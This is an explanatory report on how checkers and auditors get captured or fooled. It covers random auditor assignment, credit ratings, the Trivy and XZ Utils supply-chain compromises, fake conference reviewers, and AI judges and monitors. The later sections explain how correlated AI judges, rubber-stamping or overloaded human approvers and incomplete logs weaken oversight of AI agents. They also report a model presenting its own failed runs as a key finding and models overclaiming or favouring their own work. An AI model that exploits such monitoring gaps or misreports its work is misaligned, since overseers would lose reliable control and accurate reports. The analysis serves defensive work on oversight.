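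These results measure the towns' finances, so they don't show how often auditors had lied. They do provide evidence that auditors can be captured through their career hopes, because the improvement was larger where the last auditor chosen by the mayor had been in a first term and could still hope for reappointment. The Italian reform had no equivalent of Gujarat's random backchecks or accuracy bonus, which suggests that taking the choice of auditor away from the client can help by itself. The reform also brought new experience requirements, but small towns that received auditors new to municipal work benefited too.

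In December 2019, large municipalities persuaded the government to let them choose the head of their audit committee again. Vannutelli suggests that reforms that take this choice away are rare because auditors and the bodies they audit both lobby against them.

### Credit ratings under different paymasters

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while it alone charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The average rise was small, about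 a fifth of a rating category, and it occurred only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

A higher rating could also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting defaults than those paid by investors. A contract with the issuer may give an agency information that outsiders can't get. The agency might still favour its clients slightly, so the two findings are compatible.

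Charging investors instead doesn't guarantee honesty, because some investors want high ratings too. American life insurers have to hold more capital against riskier bonds, so a generous rating saves them money. Their holdings of bonds with private ratings, which only the paying investor sees, grew tenfold to $478 billion by 2025. Users of these ratings say they want to keep sensitive information confidential. Drexler and Polacek (2026) tested this explanation in *Market Knows Best*. When capital rules changed, the insurers that faced the largest increases in required capital turned to private ratings the most. A desire for confidentiality would not explain this pattern.

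Among investment-grade bonds, privately rated ones defaulted more often than comparable publicly rated ones, a gap equivalent to about three notches on the rating scale. Across all bonds the gap was only about one notch. Some of the extra interest that privately rated bonds pay also reflects how hard they are to sell, which ratings don't try to measure. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier study, likewise reports that investor-paid ratings were biased towards what clients wanted. The bias was weaker for companies with more sophisticated investors, who could presumably recognise it.

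After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress came close to imposing something like Gujarat's random assignment. The U.S. Code (2010) required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to stop issuers from choosing who gives certain complex investments their initial rating, unless the SEC found a better alternative. The SEC's December 2012 report set out three options and recommended a roundtable to discuss them, according to the law firm Orrick.

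### The case for client-paid audits

Letting clients hire their own auditors has advantages. A company can book an audit when it needs one, and an auditor who returns every year gets to know the business. Clients may also show a familiar auditor documents they would keep from a stranger. An audit firm with a valuable reputation has a reason to protect it.

The Gujarat experiment provides a rough test of whether assigning auditors at random disrupts auditing. In both years 70% of treatment plants submitted an audit, compared with 74% of control plants in the first year and 64% in the second, so random assignment caused no obvious disruption. But these audits were due once a year and a few weeks' delay did little harm, whereas a company that needs a rating before it can sell a bond may lose money every day it waits.

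Familiarity with the client can't have helped much in Gujarat either, since pollution sampling follows standard procedures. It matters more in financial auditing, where learning a client's books takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. Italy uses three-year terms, and even with these, Vannutelli found that random assignment worked better when the auditor had more expertise. A lottery among qualified specialists would keep some of the benefit of expertise, if there are enough specialists.

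Access is the strongest argument for a close relationship, as Bonsall's results suggest. A law can secure some of that access without the client's goodwill. India's new rules let auditors working for the government enter a plant and take samples. It is harder to force managers to explain their plans candidly to a credit analyst, or an AI company to help outsiders understand its unreleased models.

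The argument that reputation keeps auditors honest is the weakest. Plants in Gujarat paid somewhat more for auditors known for accuracy, but auditors still hid most violations. Credit rating is much more concentrated, and the agencies have famous names to protect. Even so, the three largest doubled their annual revenue to over $6 billion between 2002 and 2007, mostly by rating the complex products behind the financial crisis, according to a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Reputation keeps a verifier honest when the people who rely on its verdicts hire it, but a client with something to hide may prefer a verifier known for leniency.

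The market for carbon offsets still relies on auditors that clients choose. Companies buy offsets to compensate for their emissions by funding cuts elsewhere, and project developers hire the auditors who confirm those cuts. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) describes a study by Coglianese and Giles of 95 projects that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits significantly. All 95 were on the register of Verra, the largest registry, which requires audits. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Giles says a negative verdict could be "potentially fatal" for an auditor. Verra replies in *Beyond the Headlines* that the critics misunderstand third-party auditing, and it disputes some of the research they cite. Verra has an obvious interest in the matter, but the study looked only at projects already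 under suspicion, so it can't show how often auditors are wrong overall, as random backchecks across the whole register would.

Auditors can be independent without public funding. Under Gujarat's 2015 scheme, plants still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and they don't choose the auditor. A plant that dislikes its report therefore can't switch to a more lenient auditor.

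## Taking over checking tools and reviewer accounts

An attacker can take over a checking tool or reviewer account without anyone's cooperation, whereas a factory that captures its auditor still needs the auditor to go along with it. After a takeover, the people who rely on the verifier may notice no change.

Security scanners make good targets because they have to read a company's code and often run on machines that also hold passwords and keys to its other systems. People also tend to trust a security tool more than an unfamiliar program, and many let it update itself because an outdated scanner may miss recent flaws.

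These habits put the most diligent users at the greatest risk. If a poisoned version of a scanner is available for three hours, a company that scans its code every hour with the latest version is certain to run it, while one that scans once a week, at a random time, has a 3 in 168 chance, or less than 2%.

### The Trivy compromise

Aqua Security maintains Trivy, a free scanner. ARMO (2026), another security company, counts more than 100 million downloads from Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software. The number of users is much smaller because automated systems download the same program repeatedly, but Trivy is clearly popular.

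On 28 February 2026 an autonomous bot stole one of the Trivy project's access credentials, according to the security company StepSecurity (2026). Aqua Security disclosed the theft the next day and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March intruders used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). They also redirected nearly all the version labels of a Trivy add-on to malicious code, so even companies that had requested a specific older version received it.

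The Trivy team contained this attack in about three hours, but the intruders got back in and published two more poisoned versions on 22 March. Docker (2026) warned that customers who had fetched these versions, or the "latest" one, between 19 and 23 March might have had passwords and keys stolen. Aqua Security says its commercial version was not affected because the company builds it on separate systems and adds changes from the free version only after a delay and a security review. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible.

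Some of the stolen credentials gave access to other tools. *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) describes the cycle used by TeamPCP, the group blamed for the attack. The group poisons a tool that programmers use, steals the credentials of programmers who make other tools, and then poisons those tools too.

By 27 March, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026) listed compromised products from Checkmarx, which also makes security scanners, and LiteLLM, a program that connects users to more than 100 AI models. Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) reports that investigators at the monitoring company Datadog traced the LiteLLM compromise to Trivy. In May, TeamPCP claimed to have accessed at least 3,800 code repositories belonging to GitHub, after one of GitHub's developers installed a poisoned extension.

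Australian police put the damage from the whole campaign at more than 1,000 organisations and 500,000 exposed credentials, while the security firm CloudSEK counted over 2,500 organisations that lost secrets through LiteLLM alone. Part of the difference may be that the police and CloudSEK counted different things, since an organisation can lose a password without suffering a break-in. Martin (2026) reports in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* that in August the police charged two men in Western Australia over their alleged membership of the group.

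### The European Commission breach

The European Commission received the poisoned Trivy through its normal software updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports that on 19 March the intruders obtained a key with management rights to one of the Commission's accounts on Amazon's cloud service, which hosts its public websites. They used the key the same day to look for more credentials.

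On 24 March, the Commission's security staff received the first alerts about unusual network traffic and possible misuse of the account. The next day, the Commission informed CERT-EU and disabled the key. By then the intruders had copied about 91.7 GB of compressed data, or 340 GB uncompressed. An extortion group called ShinyHunters published the data on 28 March.

The data came from the websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service, 42 of them internal and at least 29 of them other EU bodies. The data included names, email addresses and nearly 52,000 files of outgoing email, most of them automated notices with little content. The websites stayed online, and CERT-EU found no sign that the intruders had moved into other Commission accounts.

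CERT-EU has high confidence that the attackers got in through Trivy. The evidence is circumstantial but persuasive. The Commission was running a poisoned version of Trivy, and on the day of the attack it lost the kind of key that the poisoned code looked for.

A faster response might have reduced the loss. Aqua Security published guidance for Trivy's users on 20 March, but the stolen key worked until 25 March. The company had made a similar mistake after the February theft.

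Investigators have shown that the intruders used Trivy to gain access, but not that they altered its findings. The malicious code ran alongside the genuine scanner, which produced its normal results.

Someone who can replace a scanner's code could presumably also make it overlook a particular flaw. That might be harder to notice than a theft, because the Commission's alerts came partly from the unusual traffic, and a missing warning creates none. A company could adapt the backcheck to look for missing warnings by running a second, unrelated scanner on a random sample of its code.

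### Taking over a maintainer's role: XZ Utils

An adversary can also take over a checker's job. The best-known example is XZ Utils, a free set of file-compression programs included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone, as an unpaid hobby. Its maintainer is a verifier, even though XZ Utils is not a checking tool, because users rely on him to examine other people's changes before releasing them.

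In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful improvements. In spring 2022, other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share control. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By 2023, Jia Tan was publishing releases.

In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions with a hidden back door that could have let its makers into many Linux computers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found it after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. He disclosed it on 29 March, when it had reached mainly test versions of Linux. Many people suspect that one group ran both Jia Tan's account and the accounts that pressured Collin, but this remains an inference. They suspect it because several of the accounts pressuring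 him had almost no other history.

The complaints worked a little like flooding. Collin was tired and working alone, with more requests than he could handle, and each complaint made an offer of help more attractive. Maintainers who receive as many reports as curl did might be open to the same kind of offer.

Takeovers have since become faster. Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust, whereas the Trivy intruders used stolen access to publish a poisoned version within three weeks of the first break-in, which a bot carried out. AI tools can now write useful code, so a patient adversary could probably build a good reputation on many projects at once. A long record of helpful contributions is therefore weaker evidence of good faith than it was in 2021.

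GitHub now lets projects lock a published release so that nobody can redirect its label. Trivy turned this on in early March 2026, but most of its labels belonged to older releases. One recent version escaped the attack, and the project's security advisory, GCVE's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23* (2026), credits the lock. But Aqua Security gives two different explanations, so the escape is weak evidence that locking works.

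### Fake reviewers at AI conferences

Fake reviewers take over reviewing roles to change the verdict. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff at OpenReview, which ICLR and many other AI conferences use, found 94 profiles with fake identities when they investigated suspicious accounts in early 2024 and April 2025. Some belonged to meta-reviewers, who do the same job as ICLR's area chairs.

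Dishonest researchers signed up to review under the names and publication records of real scientists, then tried to get assigned to their own papers so they could praise them. Some created several fake reviewers to improve their odds. Others teamed up and reviewed one another's work favourably.

One fake review can raise a borderline paper's average score enough to get it accepted, unless the meta-reviewer notices that the praise is empty. Suppose four honest reviewers would give a paper 4, 5, 5 and 6 out of ten, for an average of 5. If a fake reviewer replaces the one who would have given it a 4, and gives it an 8, the average rises to 6.

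All 94 profiles had passed an email check, in which the owner clicks a link to confirm an address. Of the addresses, 92 were from well-known universities and two were from defunct institutions. Many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses under names they choose, so an address that looks like a professor's may belong to somebody else.

Shah, who sits on OpenReview's board, said that staff had blocked all 94 fakes "before they could do any real damage", according to Retraction Watch's *University email addresses no longer effective bulwark against fake peer review* (2025). His statement can only cover the fakes that staff found. He also estimated that about one in 200 reviewer profiles could be fake. At that rate, about 90 of the people who reviewed for ICLR in 2026 would have been impostors. The one-in-200 figure is one expert's guess from experience and may be far too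 high or too low.

Shah and colleagues recommend that conferences check whether reviewers wrote the papers they list, for example by confirming that the same account submitted them. Organisers could also require an established researcher to vouch for each new reviewer, and could look closely at profiles created shortly before a deadline. OpenReview had adopted several of the recommendations by 2025, though the researchers do not specify which.

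OpenReview still activates a profile immediately if the user signs up with a university or employer email address, while a profile with an address from a public email service can take up to two weeks, according to *Signing up for OpenReview*. ECCV's *How to Complete Your OpenReview Profile*, written for a 2026 computer vision conference, describes the same rule. The 92 impostors with university addresses would apparently have had their profiles activated immediately. But an active profile doesn't make someone a reviewer, and a conference may catch impostors later.

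Publishers have started to combine several kinds of proof of identity. A slide deck hosted by ChronosHub, a publishing software company, presents a framework with checks ranging from a university email address to a video call or passport check, depending on the risk. Another option is ORCID, a service that gives researchers a permanent identification number. Since January 2026, the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language and computing, has distinguished verified from unverified authors, largely by their ORCID numbers (*Verified authors* (2026)). This system covers only authors, not reviewers, and Shah and colleagues point out that ORCID doesn't check who someone is or stop them from registering twice.

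Strict identity checks would also exclude honest people. A retired scientist may have no university address, and some researchers may not want to send a passport to a conference they are helping for free. Any organisation that collects names can expose them, as the ICLR leak showed. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) proposes that a trusted body verify people privately and let them use a stable pseudonym in public. That would hide names from readers, but the trusted body would itself become a target.

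Passport checks would not stop two friends who agree to praise each other's papers. Assigning reviewers partly at random makes it harder for both colluding friends and fake reviewers to get the papers they want. If 200 people are qualified to review a paper and it needs four reviewers, a fake reviewer has a 2% chance of getting it in a fully random draw. An author who controls five of the 200 profiles has about a 10% chance of getting at least one of them assigned. Random assignment also sends some papers to reviewers who know the subject less well.

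### Limiting what a hijacked tool can do

No check will stop every takeover, so limiting what an intruder gains from one also matters. Under the principle of least privilege, a program or person should have only the access the job requires. A scanner that reads code doesn't need a key that manages cloud accounts. If a company scans its code on one machine and publishes its software from another, a poisoned scanner may steal the code but can't reach the publishing keys. InfoQ (2026) lists limited credentials and isolated machines among the practices experts recommend after the Trivy attack.

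Some scanners do need a key, for instance to check the settings of a cloud account. The company can make that key read-only and set it to expire after an hour. The intruders at the Commission started exploring on the day they got in, so they might still have taken something before a short-lived key expired. But they would have needed another way in to stay until 24 March.

Users can protect themselves against altered versions of a program by pinning it, which means requesting one exact copy, identified by a fingerprint calculated from its contents. Intruders who move a version label to different code can't give that code the same fingerprint. Pinning a safe copy of the Trivy add-on protected most people who did so, but not those whose copy dated from before April 2025. Those copies fetched a second component without pinning it, and the intruders had put malicious code in that component too.

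A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a release. Checking signatures could have exposed the redirected Trivy labels, because the substituted code, unlike the original, was unsigned. It would not have helped with XZ Utils, because Jia Tan was authorized to sign the releases.

Two-person approval would have been a more direct obstacle to Jia Tan. If thieves have a 2% chance of getting into any one maintainer's account, and the accounts are independent, they have only a 0.04% chance of getting into both of the accounts they would need. The rule has to cover automated accounts too, since the Trivy intruders used one to start a release. It also requires two real people, and Collin had hardly anyone else to ask. Some form of identity check is needed as well, because a group that can invent several impatient users can also invent a second maintainer.

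### Whether to update at once or wait

CERT-EU advises organisations to pin some of their tools to specific versions and check the signatures on updates, but also to keep all their software up to date. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but they conflict, because a company that installs every update immediately will sometimes install a poisoned one, and waiting leaves known flaws unpatched.

Waiting a week to install new releases would have avoided all the poisoned Trivy versions, since the longest period of risk was a little over three days. A week would not have been enough for XZ Utils, whose first poisoned version was available for about five weeks, though Linux distributions that take months to adopt new software escaped it.

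Whether a company should install an update immediately or wait a week depends on the update. Suppose that a poisoned update and an attack through an unfixed flaw would cost the company the same amount, and that one update in 2,000 is poisoned in a way that a week's wait would reveal. Waiting then avoids a 0.05% risk. The company should wait if criminals have only a 0.01% chance of using the flaw against it that week, but update immediately if they are already exploiting the flaw and the chance is 2%. It is hard to tell the two situations apart quickly, and an adversary might label a poisoned update as urgent.

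Waiting also relies on other people installing new versions first. Freund found the XZ back door because he was using a test version of Linux. If everyone had waited five weeks, the poisoned version might have gone unnoticed for longer. A large organisation can reduce this problem by trying new versions on a machine that holds no secrets and watching for unusual behaviour.

Caution can also disrupt honest work. After the Trivy attack, the Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of free software projects, disabled every add-on it had allowed on the basis that GitHub listed its maker as a "verified creator". The foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) warned projects that this might break their automated builds and that they would have to request approval for each add-on they needed. This disruption seems reasonable during an investigation, but people who can't get their work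 done will soon look for ways around the rules.

Companies can avoid part of the dilemma with scanners, because many scanners, including Trivy, download their list of known flaws separately from the program. A company can update the list every day and still wait a week before installing a new version of the program. An attacker who took over the list could make the scanner miss a flaw, but would find it much harder to steal passwords that way.

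## AI systems that check content or other AI systems

An AI model can check far more material than people can. It can read every incoming post, code change or agent log, at any hour, for a small fraction of a reviewer's salary. It also cannot be intimidated with lawsuits or visa bans.

Automated checking can still leave people overloaded. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts a day, of which 100 break its rules, and its staff can read 500. A model reads all of them and correctly classifies 90% of the violations and 90% of the harmless posts. It flags 90 violations, but also 990 harmless posts. If staff have to confirm every flag, they must review 1,080 posts a day, more than twice what they can read, and only one in twelve is a real violation.

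The people who run an AI checker are as exposed to pressure as before, and a lawyer's letter can still persuade a company to switch the checker off. The model's supplier also influences the verdicts. It trains the model to treat some things as acceptable and others not, can change that in an update, and can cut a customer off. A newsroom that uses an AI company's model to check claims about AI companies depends on a company it is supposed to scrutinise.

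Adversaries can also manipulate automated checkers. Copies of a model share its weaknesses, so an attack that works against one copy will probably work against all of them.

### How shared mistakes weaken a second opinion

Suppose two checkers each miss a fault with probability p. If their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, both miss it with probability p². Correlated errors make this more likely. The correlation ρ is 0 if one checker's misses reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same faults:

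probability that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 20% of faults, both miss 4% of faults when the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0, 12% when it is 0.5 and 20% when it is 1. Of every 100 faults the first checker misses, the second therefore catches an average of 80, 40 or none, respectively.

A similar formula shows how many independent checkers a panel of n is worth:

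effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average vote of nine checkers with a correlation of 0.5 has about as much chance variation as the average vote of 1.8 independent checkers. This effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so a thousand such checkers would still be equivalent to slightly fewer than two independent ones.

The correlation between pairs of checkers doesn't show how often a whole panel will miss a fault. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives an example in which each checker misses 10% of faults and the correlation is about 0.44, so any two checkers both miss 4.9% of faults. If that happens because all the checkers have the same blind spot, all nine checkers on a panel still miss 4.6%. If some faults are merely harder to spot than others, each extra checker has another chance to catch them,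 and all nine miss only 0.9%. Testing checkers in pairs can't distinguish the two situations, so at least three have to be tested together.

The difference matters under attack because an adversary who finds a shared blind spot can exploit it every time, regardless of the average miss rate on ordinary cases.

### Nine AI judges with about two votes

Developers often use language models to judge the output of other models, and some combine judges from several companies in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested whether they do in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven families, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and the majority label counted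 as the right answer.

The nine AI judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391, which made the group equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, so adding the other eight barely improved accuracy.

All nine judge models gave the same verdict on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the models had judged independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

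Choosing models from different companies barely helped. Errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 between two models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes didn't solve the problem either, and the most stable one closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

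The effective number stayed between 1.94 and 2.48 across three sets of sentences, several ways of asking the question and a test in which the models chose the better of two answers. In all of these tasks the models chose from a short list of verdicts, so the result may not carry over to reviewing code or monitoring an agent. The judges are also no longer the strongest models. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, but this explains only a little of why the number was low, since it was still 2.67 on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

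People seemed to do better. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. But this comparison is biased in people's favor, because a mistake that most of them made would have counted as the right answer.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat higher figure for ten other judges, which counted as 3.51 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24. Using different models therefore reduced the correlation but still left the judges far from independent. Ignoring this correlation can make a weak result appear statistically significant. In one example, 1,000 votes passed the usual threshold when the analysis treated every vote as independent (z = 2.03) but fell well short when it did not (z =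 1.52).

### Models that prefer their own work

A model that grades its own work may repeat every mistake it made in writing it. It wrote the answer according to what it has learned to treat as good, and it presumably grades by the same standard.

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch's staff judged which work was better, and they may favor charts and reports that look like Epoch's.

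In an earlier round of the tests described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A second copy of GPT-6 Astra, asked to check the report, might well have approved it.

More capable models don't seem to judge their own output more fairly. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

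In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The models favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly, but a judge's character did change its scores. A supplier that adjusts its model's personality may therefore unintentionally change the verdicts of every checker built on it.

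An AI judge's slight preference for its own model family can decide a close contest. Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge picks the answer from its own family 55% of the time. After 1,000 comparisons, the score will be about 550 to 450, which looks like a clear lead. Running more comparisons would make the false result look more certain.

### Grading an auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading the independence of an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three separate scales, whereas people usually describe an auditor as either independent or not. The first scale covers the "principal", meaning whoever controls the auditor, and includes the old problem of clients who choose and pay their own auditors. The second covers the "substrate", meaning technical components such as the model, its tools and the computers it runs on. The third covers who could have tampered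 with the evidence.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technical components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI or its operators review their own work | Same model, tools and hosting | The AI's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different model version, some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the operator or provider could rewrite |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited organisation pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness |
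| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays | No shared AI model, plus fixed rule-based checks | Records from hardware that proves which code ran |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs to defeat only one of the three protections. For example, an auditor appointed by a regulator scores 3 on the first scale, but the audit still gets a 0 if that auditor uses the audited company's own model and relies on the AI's own account of what it did.

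An auditor who can't find out which model a product uses may score its components no higher than 1. This rule makes sense because two products with different names may run on the same model. Even an honest list of components may not be enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safety rules that shipped with most of them silently switched off, so they want auditors to record what was actually running.

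According to a calculation comparing different kinds of audit, an ordinary internal audit would uncover 5.9% of the faults that an AI agent had missed, counting only the kinds of fault that leave a trace in the provider's logs. In this type of audit, a company's own team relies on those logs and uses a second agent from the same model family.

That number comes from assumptions, not from measuring a real audit. The calculation assumes that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's, so the second agent catches only 9.9% of what the first one missed. It also assumes that the team reports 60% of what its agent catches, which leaves 5.9%. Other plausible values for the shared misses and the reporting rate give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out any faults that the human team would find for itself, so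 a real internal audit could do much better than this.

The same calculation shows a weakness in the grading, because an audit with a lower overall grade can do better on the faults it is worst at finding. An internal team with separate technology and the best evidence finds 51.6% of those faults but gets an overall grade of only 1. An audit that scores 2 on every scale finds 45.8%. These figures also rest on assumptions, but they show how a strong result on one scale can make up for a weak one on another. A buyer should therefore ask for all three grades.

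### Records that nobody can secretly change

An AI's own account of its work is the weakest evidence because the AI may be mistaken or dishonest. Epoch's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". In its test, the best attempts by recent models achieved only 15% of the improvement that human researchers had published.

An AI agent can't rewrite ordinary logs, but the company that runs it often can. Attestable evidence lets an outsider detect such changes. The system signs each record as it is made and gives an outside witness a fingerprint calculated from the whole log. If the company later deletes a line, the log no longer matches the fingerprint.

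A company could still invent a record before signing it. To rule this out, the agent can run in a sealed part of a chip that issues a signed statement identifying the exact code running there. Auditors can then confirm that the record came from that code. They still have to trust the chip's maker, and the agent may behave badly even when it runs the right code.

A record can be authentic and still be incomplete. Suppose an agent takes 1,400 actions and the logging tool stops recording after the first 1,000. The log's signature and fingerprint are valid, and the auditor finds nothing wrong in it, but any of the last 400 actions could have been harmful.

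Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a similar problem at a company that provides verification tools. The company had recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses but had to exclude 82 because it might have captured only part of the page. Of those 82 recordings, 74 were exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the most the tool could read. Comparing the lengths of recordings wouldn't have been a safe way to notice changes either, because 294 of the 298 pages that changed between visits stayed the same length.

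Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover, and what it left out and why. Someone can lie in such a statement, but an auditor who knows an agent was supposed to log every payment can compare the log with the bank's records.

### Overloading the people who approve AI actions

Some AI agents ask a person for permission before they delete a file, spend money or send an email. Suppose an agent asks 40 times an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to read properly. One agent then takes up 20 minutes of the person's hour, and three take up all of it. As with reports to a security team, requests start to pile up well before that point. With ten agents, the person has nine seconds for each request and has to either skim the requests or keep the agents waiting.

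Harmful requests are also rare, which makes it hard to stay alert. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a person supervising one agent will see one about every 25 hours, or roughly every three working days. By then they will have approved hundreds of harmless requests in a row, and approving every request without reading it would have been the right decision 99.9% of the time.

For the same reason, approval rates are a poor measure of how carefully people check. A perfect reviewer in this example approves 99.9% of requests and a careless one approves 100%. It would be more useful to measure how many harmful requests people stop, which usually means slipping in test requests whose right answer is known. The tests would also have to cover the whole working day. A reviewer who stops nine in ten harmful requests in the morning and five in ten by late afternoon stops seven in ten on average, but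 an adversary who can choose the time will face the late-afternoon rate.

Even organisations whose business is checking don't always collect such figures. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reviewed the six largest UK audit firms and found that none formally monitored how its automated tools affected audit quality. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that five of the six had no indicators for measuring this effect.

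### When a human check adds a second opinion

Relying too much on an AI's verdict has the same effect as sharing its blind spots. Suppose an AI monitor and a human reviewer each miss 20% of harmful actions, for unrelated reasons. Together they miss 4%. Now suppose the reviewer sees the monitor's verdict first and accepts it half the time without checking. When the monitor misses a harmful action, the reviewer accepts the wrong verdict in 50% of cases and misses the action independently in another 10%. The reviewer therefore misses 60% of what the monitor missed, so together they miss 12% of harmful actions, as if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. In this simple case, the correlation equals the share of verdicts the reviewer accepts without checking.

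The reviewer's record would not show the problem, because they still miss 20% of harmful actions overall. Asking them to decide before they see the monitor's verdict would help, but each case would take longer.

The reviewer also needs to see the original material. Someone who reads an AI's summary of a log can't notice an action that the summary leaves out. A person who repeats the check from the original records shares none of the AI's technical components, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, although the same cases may be difficult for both.

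People or systems that work separately can still make the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently from one specification, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. An AI monitor and a human reviewer who follow the same written policy could likewise both overlook something the policy doesn't mention.

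A second check can slightly increase the share of approved actions that are harmful. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, 50 of them harmful, and the monitor stops 40 of those while letting all 950 harmless ones through. About 1.04% of the actions that go ahead are harmful. A tired reviewer then accepts the monitor's decision on the remaining ten harmful actions but wrongly blocks 95 harmless ones that look unfamiliar. The ten harmful actions now make up about 1.16% of those that go ahead.

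People with limited time could review only the cases on which AI judges disagree. In Kohli's main test, this would have caught about 251 of the panel's 280 wrong verdicts. But the judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 cases, so people would still have had to review about two thirds of them. The other 29 wrong verdicts were unanimous, so nobody would have reviewed them. Checking a random 100 of the unanimous verdicts would have turned up about nine errors, enough to warn people that unanimous judges can be wrong.

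## Who controls the evaluators of frontier AI models

Frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, normally run only on computers their developers control. To test one before release, even an outside evaluator with excellent judges needs access to the model, computing power, enough time, money, permission to publish and protection from lawsuits. The developer can often withdraw several of these at once.

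If an evaluation needed six things, each from an unrelated supplier with a 10% chance of pulling out, about 53% of evaluations (0.9⁶) would be published. If one company supplied all six and pulled out 10% of the time, 90% would be published. But the company could stop the evaluations that were going badly for it, whereas unrelated suppliers would pull out more or less at random.

### What evaluators need from others

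Outside evaluations usually happen because a frontier company opts in or pays for them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Many evaluators get only "black-box" access, meaning they can send a model questions and read its answers, much as a customer would. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists what a deeper assessment may need, including training details, source code, logs and a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual refusals. If an ordinary model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester learns that the refusal works, but not what the model could do for someone who got around it.

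Developers decide who gets deeper access to their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have given it to the US and UK government institutes, and to METR and Apollo in pilot projects. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors, so readers can't ask them how much they saw.

A developer can also publish its own results without having anyone else repeat the tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy 90% for its commitment to share results but 50% for replication, because the policy doesn't require third parties to reproduce them.

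Computing power often comes as free credits, which the provider can decline to renew. The team behind IrokoBench, a 2025 test of language models in African languages, relied on credits from five sources, each with its own application and time limit, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

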